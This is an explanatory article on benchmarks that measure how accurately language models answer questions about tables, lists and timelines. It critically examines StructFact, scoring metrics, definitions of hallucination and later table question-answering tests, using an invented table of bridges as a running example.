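# Measuring the factual reliability of language models on tables, lists and timelines

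## Tables, lists and timelines as input to a language model

Structured data are facts arranged in fixed positions, such as the cells of a table, the items of a list or the dated entries of a timeline. Examples include railway timetables, blood test results, league standings and quarterly accounts. People now paste such data into language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask questions about them. Researchers can check the replies fairly objectively. They give a model some evidence (the table, list, timeline or text that goes with the question), ask for something that the evidence settles, and compare the reply with a known answer. Sometimes they ask for something that the evidence does not settle, in which case the correct reply is that there is not enough information.

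### From grid to string

A table has two dimensions and the input of a language model has one. Somebody, or some piece of software, must therefore write the table out as a single string of text, a step called serialization. The most common notation for this, according to the survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), is Markdown, which puts a vertical bar between cells and a row of dashes under the column headers. An invented record of four bridges looks like this in Markdown:

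```
| Bridge | Town    | Opened | Length (m) |
|--------|---------|--------|------------|
| Alder  | Norwick | 1931   | 420        |
| Birch  | Norwick | 1958   | 610        |
| Cedar  | Eastham | 1974   |            |
| Dove   | Eastham | 1999   | 350        |
```

A short list of latitudes goes with it: Norwick 52.6, Eastham 51.2. A timeline of the same bridges would begin "1931: Alder opens; 1958: Birch opens".

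The model receives this table as a sequence of characters, line breaks included, in which only the pattern of bars marks the columns. A person sees 350 under "Length (m)", but in the string fifteen other data cells stand between that header and the 350. In a table of 200 such rows, 799 cells would separate the header from the last length. Some notations, such as JSON (a format for exchanging data between programs), can avoid this problem by repeating the column name beside every value, though this makes the text longer. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports slightly more accurate answers from JSON than from Markdown or LaTeX (the typesetting language of scientific papers), and suggests that in longer tables a header that appears only once becomes harder to use from within the rows. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it rests on statistics of the model's internal attention. *FEVEROUS*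 (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier fact-checking dataset, similarly attached the nearest row and column headers to every cell.

Swapping the Alder and Dove rows changes the string but not any fact about the bridges. *Reasoning Factual Knowledge in Structured Data with Large Language Models* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) calls this order invariance and points out that it conflicts with a model's training on prose, where word order affects meaning. Row order does matter for some questions, such as those about which row comes next. These made up 5.5% of the 200 table questions that Pasupat and Liang (2015) classified by hand in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*.

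Blank cells are also ambiguous. Cedar's length appears as two bars with nothing between them, which could mean that the figure is unknown, lost or not entered yet. Merged cells add to the ambiguity because Markdown cannot represent them, as Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) note in *LTEM*. If the county clerk had typed "Norwick" once across the Alder and Birch rows, a careless conversion would leave Birch's town blank. That blank would mean "same as above" but look identical to Cedar's, where the number is missing. Pasupat and Liang avoided this problem by copying the content of a merged cell into every position it covered.

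The effect of notation on accuracy has changed a good deal over time. In an early experiment, *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT, one of the first widely used language models, to judge whether statements about Wikipedia tables were true. Accuracy was 50.4% when the cells were strung together, no better than for a version that was not given the table. It rose to 65.1% when the cells were written as short sentences ("row one's game is 51; the date is February"). Reading the table down its columns instead of across its rows lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points.

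Notation affects the performance of modern models far less than that of earlier ones. Kim, Kang and Jung asked five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same questions about 1,089 artificial tables in six notations. Five of the notations averaged between 0.808 and 0.813. LaTeX averaged 0.777, partly because it led to more replies that the scoring program could not parse. The notations differed much more in length. An average table took 149 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) as comma-separated values and 392 as HTML, the language of web pages.

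That near-tie is limited evidence, because the researchers kept a question only if two small models both reproduced its reference answer, which favours easy questions. On HiTab, a collection of real tables with merged cells and stacked headers, scores dropped to about 0.29 whether the tables were in HTML, LaTeX or the researchers' own extension of Markdown. The shape of the table evidently mattered much more than the notation. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a later test on a large collection of documents, supports the same conclusion. HTML gave more correct answers than Markdown for 7 of 11 systems, mostly by modest margins, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

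### Five kinds of reasoning

The question determines what the model must do with the string. Tests of structured data mostly measure counting, comparison, temporal reasoning, spatial reasoning and multi-hop reasoning (joining two or more separate pieces of evidence). The bridges can provide an example of each, as well as a question that has no answer.

| Reasoning | Question | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
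| Counting | How many bridges opened before 1975? | 1931, 1958 and 1974 qualify | 3 |
| Comparison | Is Birch longer than Dove? | 610 m against 350 m | Yes |
| Temporal | How many years lie between the first and last openings? | 1999 − 1931 | 68 |
| Spatial and multi-hop | Which is the northernmost bridge opened after 1950? | Birch, Cedar and Dove qualify; Norwick lies north of Eastham | Birch |
| Missing data | Which bridge is the longest? | Cedar's length is blank and could exceed 610 m | Not enough information |

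A model needs only two cells to answer the comparison question, but it needs every row for the count, so skipping a single row makes the count wrong. To find the northernmost bridge, it has to combine the table and the list, which are linked only by the name of the town. It also has to apply the date condition, because the list gives one latitude for all of Norwick and Alder would otherwise tie with Birch.

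The last question is easy to get wrong. Birch has the largest recorded length, and many hurried people would answer "Birch". Much of the research separates direct answering, in which the model reads the data and replies in text, from program-based answering, in which the model writes a database query or some code and the computer runs it on the data. Running a program doesn't necessarily prevent the mistake, because a spreadsheet's ordinary maximum function skips blank cells and would also return 610, so somebody still has to notice the missing value.

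Real questions often require more than simple lookup. Pasupat and Liang sorted a sample of 200 questions and found that 13.5% asked only for the content of a cell. Another 15% needed an aggregate such as a count or sum, 24.5% needed a superlative such as "most" or "first", and 20.5% needed arithmetic or a combination of sets. Their own system could not express a further 21%.

### Scoring the answers

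Suppose a model answers the five bridge questions with 3, yes, 68, Birch, and Birch. Its accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is 4 out of 5, or 80%.

Scoring a model's answers requires a rule for what counts as correct. The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts only answers identical to the reference, so "68 years" is marked wrong when the reference is "68". Kim, Kang and Jung use two looser measures. The first normalizes both answers before comparing them, and the second extracts the numbers and allows a small tolerance. On their artificial tables, the average score was about 0.81 by the first measure and 0.94 by the second. The two figures may not cover exactly the same answers, but the gap suggests that some apparent errors were only differences in notation.

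Some questions have a set as their answer. Asked which bridges opened before 1975, a model ought to name Alder, Birch and Cedar. Precision is the share of the named items that belong in the answer, and recall is the share of the items in the answer that the model named. The reply "Alder and Birch" has a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/3. The reply "Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dove" has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3. The F1 score combines the two:

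F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.80 for the first reply and 0.86 for the second.

Researchers also use F1 for questions with a fixed choice of labels. If six of ten questions have the answer yes, three no, and one "not enough information", a model that always answers yes reaches an accuracy of 60% without using the input. Its precision on the yes class is 0.6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for that class is 0.75. Its F1 for each of the other two classes is 0. Weighted F1 averages the class scores in proportion to class size, which gives 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, lower than the model's accuracy.

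The weighting has its own drawback, because small classes hardly affect the score. In the first version of StructFact, the benchmark (standard test) that Huang and colleagues built, 5,199 questions have the answer yes, 2,881 have no, and only 260 have "not enough information". That last class contributes at most about 3 points out of 100. A model could lose nearly all of them by failing at the kind of question that Cedar's blank raises, and still score well.

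These measures also cannot distinguish a lucky answer from one reached by correct reasoning. Three bridges opened before 1975, but three bridges also have a recorded length, so a model that counted the wrong column would still score full marks. Pasupat and Liang ran into this problem constantly, because many nonsensical calculations produce the right answer when it is a small number. One method that Chen and colleagues tried on true-or-false statements reached about 65% accuracy, although their manual check implied that it found the correct chain of operations for fewer than a third of the statements.

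### Is a miscount a hallucination?

A wrong answer is any reply that does not match the reference answer. A hallucination is content stated as fact that the evidence contradicts or does not support, a definition broad enough for most work on structured data. An answer contains an omission when it leaves out items that the evidence contains and the question asks for.

These failures can occur separately. For the earlier question about which bridges opened before 1975, the answer "Alder, Birch and Cedar, which is a steel arch" names the right bridges but adds a hallucination, because the record contains nothing about steel. It is a hallucination even if Cedar happens to be a steel arch. "Alder and Birch" omits Cedar but contains nothing false, while "Only Alder and Birch" would also be a false claim. "I cannot tell" is a wrong answer, but it contains no invented information.

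Suppose the model outputs the claim that four bridges opened before 1975. The table contradicts this claim, so it is a hallucination by the definition above. But the model may not have made anything up. It may have extracted all four dates correctly and then miscounted, which we would call an arithmetic mistake if a person did it.

The literature has not settled whether a miscount is a hallucination. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes a model that calculates 5+5×5 as 50 among its examples, and by that standard a miscount surely qualifies. *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that take images as input, likewise has categories for calculation errors and errors about quantitative relations. In research on image generators, *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the term "counting hallucination" for pictures with a number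 of objects that is impossible judging by the training images. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has the broadest usage, reporting a formal definition that covers any mismatch between a model's output and the one correct output. Cossio also allows that leaving out crucial details of a document can be a hallucination.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) define hallucination more narrowly in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They ask the designer of a test to state what the reference is, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference. Claims that the reference leaves open do not count. The researchers also insist that not every wrong answer is a hallucination, since a model may have a correct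 picture of the world and still plan badly. The miscount fits their formal definition because "four bridges" is a false claim about the table. But if the model read the rows correctly and only tallied them wrongly, the error fits less well with their references to incorrect beliefs.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt. It calls the error a semantic illusion if rewording the question or changing the instructions or sampling settings produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none of these changes works. The paper's audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered the paper's survey, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and 4 said that their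 own work had done so.

A study's definition of hallucination can greatly change the rate it reports. Suppose a model gives four bad replies to the bridge questions. Asked how many bridges opened before 1975, it replies "four bridges opened before 1975" on one occasion and "I cannot tell" on another. Asked which bridge is the longest, it replies "Birch is the longest". Asked which bridges opened before 1975, it replies "Alder and Birch", without claiming that the list is complete. All four replies are hallucinations if any mismatch counts, but only three are if the error must be confident. The number falls to two if the evidence must contradict or fail to support what the model said, and to one if the table must make the claim false. These differences are one source of the disputes over hallucination labels, and a reason to look up a study's definition before its percentages.

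The choice of measure matters less when questions are short. A model that must reply yes, no or "not enough information" can invent little, and Alansari and Luqman note that hallucination is less frequent when a model selects from fixed options. On such tests, the hallucination rate is close to the error rate excluding abstentions. Omissions and invented details become separate problems mainly when the model writes long answers.

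### The early datasets

Most early tests used short answers or fixed labels. WikiTableQuestions, which Pasupat and Liang released in 2015, has 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Their system, which translated questions into queries and was not a language model in the present sense, answered 37.1% correctly. TabFact, by Chen and colleagues, has 118,275 statements on 16,573 tables, each to be judged true or false. People reached 92.1% accuracy and the best programs about 65%. TabFact has no third label for undecided cases because the annotators could not agree on it. FEVEROUS, by Aly and colleagues, does include one, "not enough information", which applies to about 5% of its 87,026 claims. These claims draw on sentences and lists as well as tables, and a system must find its own evidence in Wikipedia. The first baseline got both evidence and verdict right for 18% of claims. The Pinocchio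 benchmark, which Hu, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know About Facts?* (2023), has 20,713 questions, of which 3,944 form a "structural" task based on FEVEROUS claims. These are closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory with no evidence supplied, so the task measures what a model has retained from tables and is a poor measure of how well it reads one. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.8% and the best model tested scored 50.8%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.5%. StructFact, which followed a year later and draws partly on FEVEROUS and TabFact, again supplied the tables to the model.

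## Human-written fact questions: the StructFact benchmark

StructFact tests whether a language model can read a fact from data it is given. It contains 13,407 questions about Wikipedia tables, lists and knowledge graphs (collections of facts written as linked triples, such as "Alder, located in, Norwick"). Each question has one of three answers: yes, no, or "not sure enough", meaning not enough information. *StructFact* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests ten models from 2024 and earlier. The benchmark continues the "structural" task of Pinocchio, by Hu and colleagues, but gives the model the data. The 2024 version of StructFact had 8,340 questions and a different balance of answers, which matters for reading the scores.

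### Sources and annotators

Much of StructFact's data comes from older datasets. FEVEROUS, TabFact, SQA (linked questions about tables) and ToTTo (tables paired with sentences that describe them) supplied tables. FEVEROUS also supplied lists, and FactKG and TGQA supplied knowledge graphs. The researchers also collected tables from Wikipedia with their own software.

Twelve students with strong English produced the questions. For data that had no suitable question, they wrote one yes-or-no question for each of the benchmark's five tasks. They then rated every question from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness and fit to its task, and the researchers kept those that had a correct answer and averaged more than 7 for clarity and fit. For data that already came with a question or a claim, the students turned it into a yes-or-no question.

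This conversion can make a question easier. Huang and colleagues give an example in the 2024 version. The original question was which country won no gold medals at the 1984 Olympics, and the answer was Colombia. The new question is whether Colombia was one of the countries without a gold medal. A reader has to search the medal column for a zero to answer the original question, but only has to find Colombia's row to answer the new one, and has a fair chance of being right without looking at the table.

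To check the annotations, the researchers split the students into three groups of four and had each group review a random sample of 500 questions from another group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.92. If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the questions, a kappa of 0.92 means agreement on 96% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two annotators, was 0.83. Both values are high, but the paper does not specify whether the students agreed on the answers, the task labels or both. Two of the researchers also reviewed 50 questions per task, or about 2% of the benchmark.

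### The five tasks

Each question belongs to one task. The examples below are questions that the paper prints, slightly shortened.

| Task | Questions | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic calculation | 2,742 | Does the Polish company PGNiG have 33,071 employees? | Yes |
| Geography-time reasoning | 3,431 | Was the Khotan Mosque completed in 1870, and is it in Khotan, Xinjiang? | Yes |
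| Multi-hop reasoning | 3,394 | Did Colgate's 1952 football team beat Buffalo on October 4? | No |
| Composition understanding | 1,632 | Did the magazine *Stylus* give this album an A? | No |
| Combining structured and unstructured data | 2,208 | Does this tree have a narrow-leaved and a broad-leaved variety? | Yes |

Some of the questions are simpler than their task names suggest. The PGNiG question needs no arithmetic, because 33,071 is in the table. "Composition" refers to awkward layouts, such as merged cells, blank cells and unclear headers. In the paper's example, an election table has "N/A" in the cell for Joe Biden's 2024 running mate, so the right reply is "not sure enough". The *Stylus* question is an ordinary lookup, since the table gives a B. In the last task, the model has to combine the data with a caption, surrounding text or general knowledge. The paper's example is a shopping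 receipt that lists nuts, from which a reader can infer a possible cause of an allergy.

Two of the five printed examples have doubtful reference answers. In one, the reference answer is no, but it should be yes, because Colgate's schedule records a 13–0 win against Buffalo on October 4 and Buffalo's schedule records a 0–13 loss to Colgate on the same day. Gemma 2 9B read the schedules correctly and answered yes. A GPT model wrongly credited the win to Buffalo and answered no, which matches the reference answer. Llama 3 8B wrongly concluded that the game had not taken place on October 4 but still answered yes.

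The mosque question is less clear-cut. The table places the mosque in China but doesn't name a town, and two models answered "not sure" for that reason. The answer key lists "yes", presumably because of the mosque's name. The five illustrations suggest that some of the models' recorded errors are errors in the key, despite the high agreement between annotators. They are not a random sample, so they can't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

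### Scores of the ten models

The researchers wrote tables in Markdown and graphs as triples, and capped the data at 2,500 tokens per question. Models tend to favour the word "yes", so the researchers asked for a letter (A, B or C) instead. They ran every test with three different orders of the options and averaged the results.

GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, did best. Without examples or written reasoning, its accuracy was 65.1% and its weighted F1 was 67.1%. The table shows its results by task, next to the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common answer for that task, calculated from the paper's answer counts.

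| Task | Most common answer | GPT-4o-mini, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, weighted F1 | Ten models, average weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 52.4% (yes) | 63.93% | 64.15% | 46.85% |
| Geography-time | 50.0% (no) | 59.92% | 62.96% | 44.93% |
| Multi-hop | 49.9% (yes) | 67.56% | 69.66% | 51.16% |
| Composition | 56.7% (no) | 71.88% | 72.44% | 53.17% |
| Structured and unstructured | 55.5% (yes) | 65.94% | 68.50% | 52.94% |

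Huang and colleagues conclude that models have particular trouble with heterogeneous data, meaning data that mix numbers, dates and text, because average scores are lowest on the arithmetic and geography-time tasks. But the tasks differ in many ways besides the mixture of data types, and the researchers did not vary the mixture while keeping the questions the same. Accounting for the answer counts also changes which tasks look hard. GPT-4o-mini beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer by 17.7 percentage points on multi-hop questions and 11.5 points in arithmetic, but by only 10.4 points on the task that combines data with text, which makes that task one of its weaker ones by this measure.

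The paper compares the models with random guessing among three options, which would be right 33% of the time. This baseline is lenient because only 353 of the 13,407 questions have the answer "not sure enough". A program that always answered yes would be right 49.5% of the time, and six of the ten models scored lower than that when they had to answer at once.

The models look better on weighted F1, because always answering yes would score only about 33%. But guessing yes or no at random would score about 48%, and three of the instruction-tuned models (those with extra training in following requests) scored barely above this: Gemma 2 9B at 49.6%, Mistral 7B at 50.5% and Qwen2 7B at 52.4%.

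The problem was worse in the 2024 version, where 62.3% of the answers were yes. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 60.8%, lower than if it had answered yes every time. Only two of the ten models beat that strategy, both by less than one point. Most of the questions added later have the answer no, which made the benchmark much more informative.

Three of the models were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training in following requests. Their accuracy was between 22.8% and 29.9%, and the researchers take the much better results of the instruction-tuned versions (22.9 points better on average) as a sign that following instructions matters more than knowledge from the original training. Some of that gap is probably about the format of the reply. Any output other than A, B or C counted as wrong, and base models often produce something else. Once the prompt included a worked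 example and a request to reason step by step, the base version of Gemma 2 9B reached 56.0%, against 49.8% for the tuned version, and the base version of Qwen2 7B reached 52.7% against 43.4%. The two versions of Llama 3 8B were about equal. (On weighted F1, the tuned versions of Gemma and Llama stayed ahead.)

Written reasoning did not reliably help the tuned models. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 60.6% to 43.4% when the prompt contained no example. GPT-4o-mini lost two points of accuracy and gained one point of weighted F1. Its best weighted F1, 69.6%, came from combining reasoning with an example. On the 2024 version, taking a majority vote over several GPT-4o-mini answers left accuracy at 60.8%, and asking the model to review and correct its own answer lowered accuracy to 55.4%.

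### Matching, comparing and computing

An average over a whole task hides large differences between easy and hard questions, so the researchers divided the arithmetic questions into three groups. Numerical matching asks whether a particular number is in the data, as in the PGNiG example. Numerical comparison asks which value is larger or whether a value lies within a range. Computational analysis requires a calculation, for example to determine whether China won more than 10% of all gold medals. The researchers also divided multi-hop questions by the number of hops, where one hop joins two elements of a page, such as a cell and a caption.

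The paper gives the following F1 scores for three instruction-tuned models. The scores evidently come from the 2024 version, since the question counts match its task sizes.

| Group | Questions | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1,227 | 67.0% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Comparison | 363 | 51.8% | 42.9% | 48.9% |
| Computation | 429 | 48.1% | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| One hop | 626 | 64.8% | 56.3% | 55.7% |
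| Three hops | 237 | 70.1% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| Five hops | 50 | 67.2% | 42.8% | 49.8% |
| More than five hops | 104 | 54.7% | 35.5% | 47.3% |

The arithmetic results are the clearest in the paper. All three models did much worse on comparison than on matching, and worse again on computation, where Gemma and Qwen scored less than half as high as on matching. GPT-4o-mini also had trouble with computation but handled comparison well. Matching made up 61% of the arithmetic questions in the 2024 version, so the overall arithmetic score mostly measured how well models find a number and would overstate how well they calculate.

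The effect of hops is less regular. Gemma's score declined fairly steadily, while Llama's stayed roughly level up to five hops and then fell by more than 12 points. For GPT-4o-mini, Huang and colleagues report a 13.65% drop in F1 beyond five hops. In the 2024 version, they reported an earlier drop of 7.58% at four hops. Long chains seem to be harder, but these results don't establish a threshold at any particular length. Some groups are small, and questions with many hops probably also come with longer data.

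The composition task had only 134 questions in the 2024 version, 29 of them about missing values. Llama scored 62.6% on those 29, Gemma 69.8% and Qwen 68.4%. All three scored lower on unclear descriptions, between 47% and 54%. After the task grew to 1,632 questions, the researchers named both missing values and unclear descriptions as the main difficulties for GPT-4o-mini.

For the task that combines data with text, StructFact compares three conditions: the original text, the original text plus a description of the table written by GPT-4o, and no text. The added description helped GPT-4o-mini slightly. Removing the text hurt it substantially, especially on questions whose answer is no. In the 2024 version, results on those questions were slightly better without the text. The effect on those questions reversed when the question set grew, so it is not reliable.

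### Spatial questions

Geography-time reasoning is the largest task and seems the natural place to look for evidence about spatial reasoning. The paper illustrates it with the question of whether Washington was closer than New York to the US capital of 1792. To answer, a reader must use the date to find the capital (Philadelphia), look up the positions of the three cities, and compare two distances. This resembles the question about the northernmost bridge, where the list of latitudes determines the answer.

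Many questions in the task don't require this kind of reasoning. To check the claim about the Khotan Mosque, a model only has to match a year and a place name, without considering any distance, direction or border. The finer labels don't separate such questions from those that do require the reasoning. The researchers assigned these labels with an automatic name tagger from spaCy, a free software library for processing text. The tagger marks words as dates, times, countries and cities, natural features, or buildings. The researchers labeled a question in this task "geographical" if it named a place but no date, regardless of the reasoning it required.

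Using these labels, the researchers found that GPT-4o-mini did better on questions that name both a date and a place than on questions that name only one. They suggest that the model benefits from detailed geographical information. The three smaller models did not show this pattern.

| Names in the question | Questions | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date or time only | 1,052 | 57.3% | 34.5% | 47.1% |
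| Place only | 875 | 62.1% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| Both | 1,107 | 60.3% | 33.8% | 45.2% |

All three models scored highest when the question named only a place, and Gemma and Qwen scored lowest on questions that combined a place and a date. StructFact therefore shows that models of this generation made many mistakes on questions that mention places and dates, but it gives hardly any evidence on whether they could work out from a table which town lies further north.

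### Answering without the data

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini the questions closed-book, removing the tables, lists and graphs and telling it to use its own knowledge. The following figures are calculated from the paper's full count of answers in both conditions.

| GPT-4o-mini's answer | With the data | Without the data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, and right | 8,660 | 6,115 |
| Yes or no, and wrong | 3,447 | 3,288 |
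| "Not sure", and the key agrees | 71 | 157 |
| "Not sure", but the key has yes or no | 1,229 | 3,847 |
| Total | 13,407 | 13,407 |

Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 46.8% when the data were missing. It fell most in arithmetic, from 63.9% to 25.9%, which makes sense because few models have memorized figures such as the number of employees PGNiG had in 2011. But more than half of the errors without the data were "not sure" replies, and it seems harsh to count these as errors when the model has nothing to read.

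When GPT-4o-mini did answer yes or no, however, it was right 71.5% of the time with the data and 65.0% without them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because without the data the model answered fewer questions, presumably those it had some knowledge of. Still, 65% is well above a coin toss. The model may have remembered many of the facts, since Wikipedia is a standard part of training material, and the wording of some questions may have revealed the answer. A right answer on StructFact is therefore weak evidence that the model used the table. Other researchers later addressed this by changing the facts in the table so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer.

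The data mainly made the model answer more often. With the data, the model gave 2,704 more definite answers than without it. The number of right answers rose by 2,545, and the number of wrong definite answers rose slightly, from 3,288 to 3,447.

Those 3,447 answers are also the closest thing in StructFact to a hallucination count. They make up 25.7% of all the model's answers, or slightly less if the answer key contains errors.

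### Are the models cautious?

In all five tasks, the ten models on average answered "not sure" more often than "not sure" was the correct answer. Huang and colleagues interpret this as caution about accepting or rejecting a claim, and compare it to human behaviour. In the 2024 version, they described the GPT models as "more cautious" than the others.

When given the data, GPT-4o-mini answered "not sure" 1,300 times, although only 353 questions were undecidable. Most of these answers were misplaced. The model recognized 71 of the 353 undecidable questions (20%) and answered yes or no to the other 282. Its remaining 1,229 "not sure" answers were to questions that, according to the answer key, could be answered from the data.

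This is only slightly better than chance. If the model had given 1,300 "not sure" replies at random across the benchmark, about 34 would have been to undecidable questions. Its use of "not sure" does depend on the evidence, rising from 9.7% to 29.9% of replies when the data were missing, but it still gave a definite answer to seven out of ten of those questions.

As the mosque example suggests, some of the 1,229 misplaced doubts may have been defensible readings of incomplete tables, and the 353 undecidable questions may also include mistakes. But unless the answer key is wrong on a very large scale, "hesitant, and usually about the wrong questions" describes the counts better than "cautious".

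The model was also biased towards answering "no", rejecting 28.7% of the true statements and accepting 19.7% of the false ones. This bias doesn't help a person who wants to know what is in a table, though it could also be called a form of caution.

Weighted F1 barely reflects poor performance on "not sure" because it gives small classes little weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.1% overall but only 8.6% on "not sure". Its balanced accuracy, which gives the three answers equal weight, is 51.0%. The correct chance baseline for that measure is 33%.

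The model's probabilities were a more useful sign of doubt. The researchers found that the probability GPT-4o-mini assigned to the first token of its answer was noticeably lower when a yes or no answer was wrong. Software with access to these probabilities could flag some of the doubtful answers for a person to check, but ordinary chatbots show users only the answer.

### Shuffled and unseen data

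Huang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini handles order invariance by shuffling rows or columns and asking the same questions again. Its accuracy, weighted by task size, fell from 65.1% to 63.2% with shuffled rows and to 62.8% with shuffled columns. They call the effect marginal and credit the model with strong adaptability.

That description fits the single shuffles, but when the researchers shuffled rows and columns together, overall accuracy dropped to between 58% and 59%. (The printed accuracy and recall should be equal but differ slightly for some tasks.) The arithmetic and multi-hop tasks each lost between seven and ten points. Although every cell was still there, the model lost about a third of the benefit it had gained from the data.

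Part of this loss may occur because shuffling removes information the model needs. Many Wikipedia tables are fact boxes in which the order of the rows carries meaning. For example, the box for the Khotan Mosque has a heading row "Location" followed by a row with the country, and shuffling can separate the two. The researchers note that they did not include deliberately corrupted data, which limits what the experiment can show about robustness.

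StructFact-Unseen is meant to test models on facts they haven't memorized. Its questions use data from new Wikipedia pages, collected between December 15, 2024 and January 14, 2025. GPT-4o-mini's training data end in October 2023, so they can't include these pages. The model performed modestly worse than on the main benchmark. Its performance held up well on arithmetic and geography-time questions but declined significantly on multi-hop questions, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on remembered knowledge when a question joins several facts.

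The good result in arithmetic agrees with the closed-book test, where the model could hardly answer those questions from memory. It must therefore have been reading the numbers, which works equally well on new pages. The explanation for multi-hop questions is plausible but less certain, because the new questions may have been harder. A new page can also describe old events that the model knew from elsewhere.

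### Results for newer models

There appear to be no published StructFact results for models released in 2025 or 2026. *Structured Knowledge Representation for Reasoning in Deep Models* (Huang, 2025), the doctoral thesis of the benchmark's first author, repeats the results for the same ten models. The researchers planned to refresh StructFact-Unseen regularly, and it would need a refresh by now because current models' training data probably includes pages from the winter of 2024–25.

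The scores therefore come from small models from 2024 and earlier, and better models already existed when the paper came out. *TableEval* (2025), another benchmark of questions about tables, tested GPT-4o-mini and two stronger models of the time, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Both scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on all seven kinds of table layout, DeepSeek-R1 by 9 to 20 points. Current models would very likely score well above 65% on StructFact, although errors in the answer key would make scores near 100% hard to interpret.

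Some of the weaknesses still appeared in *SKA-Bench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, November 2025), where irrelevant material in the data and the order of the items affected how well models understood structured knowledge.

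## Counting, comparison and multi-step questions on larger and messier tables

In *Beyond Linearization*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model than any tested on StructFact, on the full test sets of two older benchmarks. It matched the answer key on 78.6% of the 4,344 questions in WikiTableQuestions and on 91.2% of the 2,024 statements in TabFact. The TabFact figure is close to the 92.1% that people reached in 2019, but the WikiTableQuestions figure looks low for such a strong model.

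### Model errors or faults in the key?

The paper describes three of the model's misses on WikiTableQuestions. The model picked a Fiat 500 at 46 miles per gallon over a Mini Cooper at 52 when asked which gets better mileage. It counted 22 when asked how many singles in a discography were only singles, but the answer key has 18. It also failed to find the name listed immediately after "Mrs S. Von Wielligh" in a table of names by year.

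The answer key is right on the car question, at least for the two rows the paper prints. The model might have read the figures as fuel consumption, where lower is better, but the paper doesn't show the model's reasoning. The key is also right about the list of names. That table has two pairs of year and name columns side by side, so the name after Mrs Von Wielligh's in the serialized string comes from the left-hand pair, while the next year's name is directly below hers in the table. Readers can't check the count of singles, because the paper prints only four rows of the table for that question.

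Three examples are weak evidence about the other 900 or so misses. Wang and colleagues took the key as correct, and there appears to be no published audit of it. But other scores in the same paper limit how many of the misses errors in the key could explain. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, matched the key on 85.4% of the questions when it used the paper's method, which rewrites a table as row-column-value triples and puts the most relevant ones first. GPT-5-mini must therefore have matched the key on at least 295 questions that Claude missed. On TabFact, where GPT-5-mini reached 95.8%, the same subtraction shows that it matched the key on more than half of the questions Claude missed. Most of Claude's misses on these questions are probably real errors, or right answers in a form that exact match rejects.

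The remaining 15% of WikiTableQuestions is more doubtful. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TABLEROUTE*, had GPT-5-mini answer each question in three ways, and at least one answer matched the answer key on 84.9% of questions. If different methods all stop near 85%, the key or the scoring rule may well be wrong for many of the rest, though very hard questions would produce the same pattern.

Faulty answer keys are common in related datasets. In *SPARTA*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) rechecked 100 questions from each of five datasets that combine tables with text, and found errors in 21 to 30 questions per dataset. In 11 of the 21 flawed questions from HybridQA, one of the five, the table and the text merely contained the same fact, which doesn't affect the answer. In another 5, the key's answer was incomplete, and in the remaining 5, it was wrong or the data didn't support any answer. A correct reply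 could therefore be penalized on about one HybridQA question in ten.

### Questions inside questions

WikiTableQuestions is also easy in one respect, because 83% of its test questions come with a table of fewer than 1,000 tokens. Park and colleagues built SPARTA to have larger tables (about 3,300 rows on average for basketball and 10,000 for films) and to control how many steps a question needs. StructFact counted the steps in questions after they were written, whereas SPARTA starts from a database query with a chosen number of steps.

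A language model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, starting with the innermost part and adding outer conditions. Software runs each partial query. If a query returns nothing, the software finds the condition that eliminated every row, and the model rewrites that condition. The finished query's result is the reference answer. A model then turns the query into an English question, and graduate students check the wording. The tested systems receive some of the facts only as text passages, so many questions require both tables and prose.

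The queries vary in depth and breadth, as the table of four bridges illustrates. "Which bridges opened after the longest bridge in the northernmost town?" has a depth of two. The reader must first find the town (Norwick), then its longest bridge (Birch, 1958), and then the bridges that opened later (Cedar and Dove). "Which bridges opened after Alder and before Dove?" has a depth of one and a breadth of two, because its two lookups don't depend on each other.

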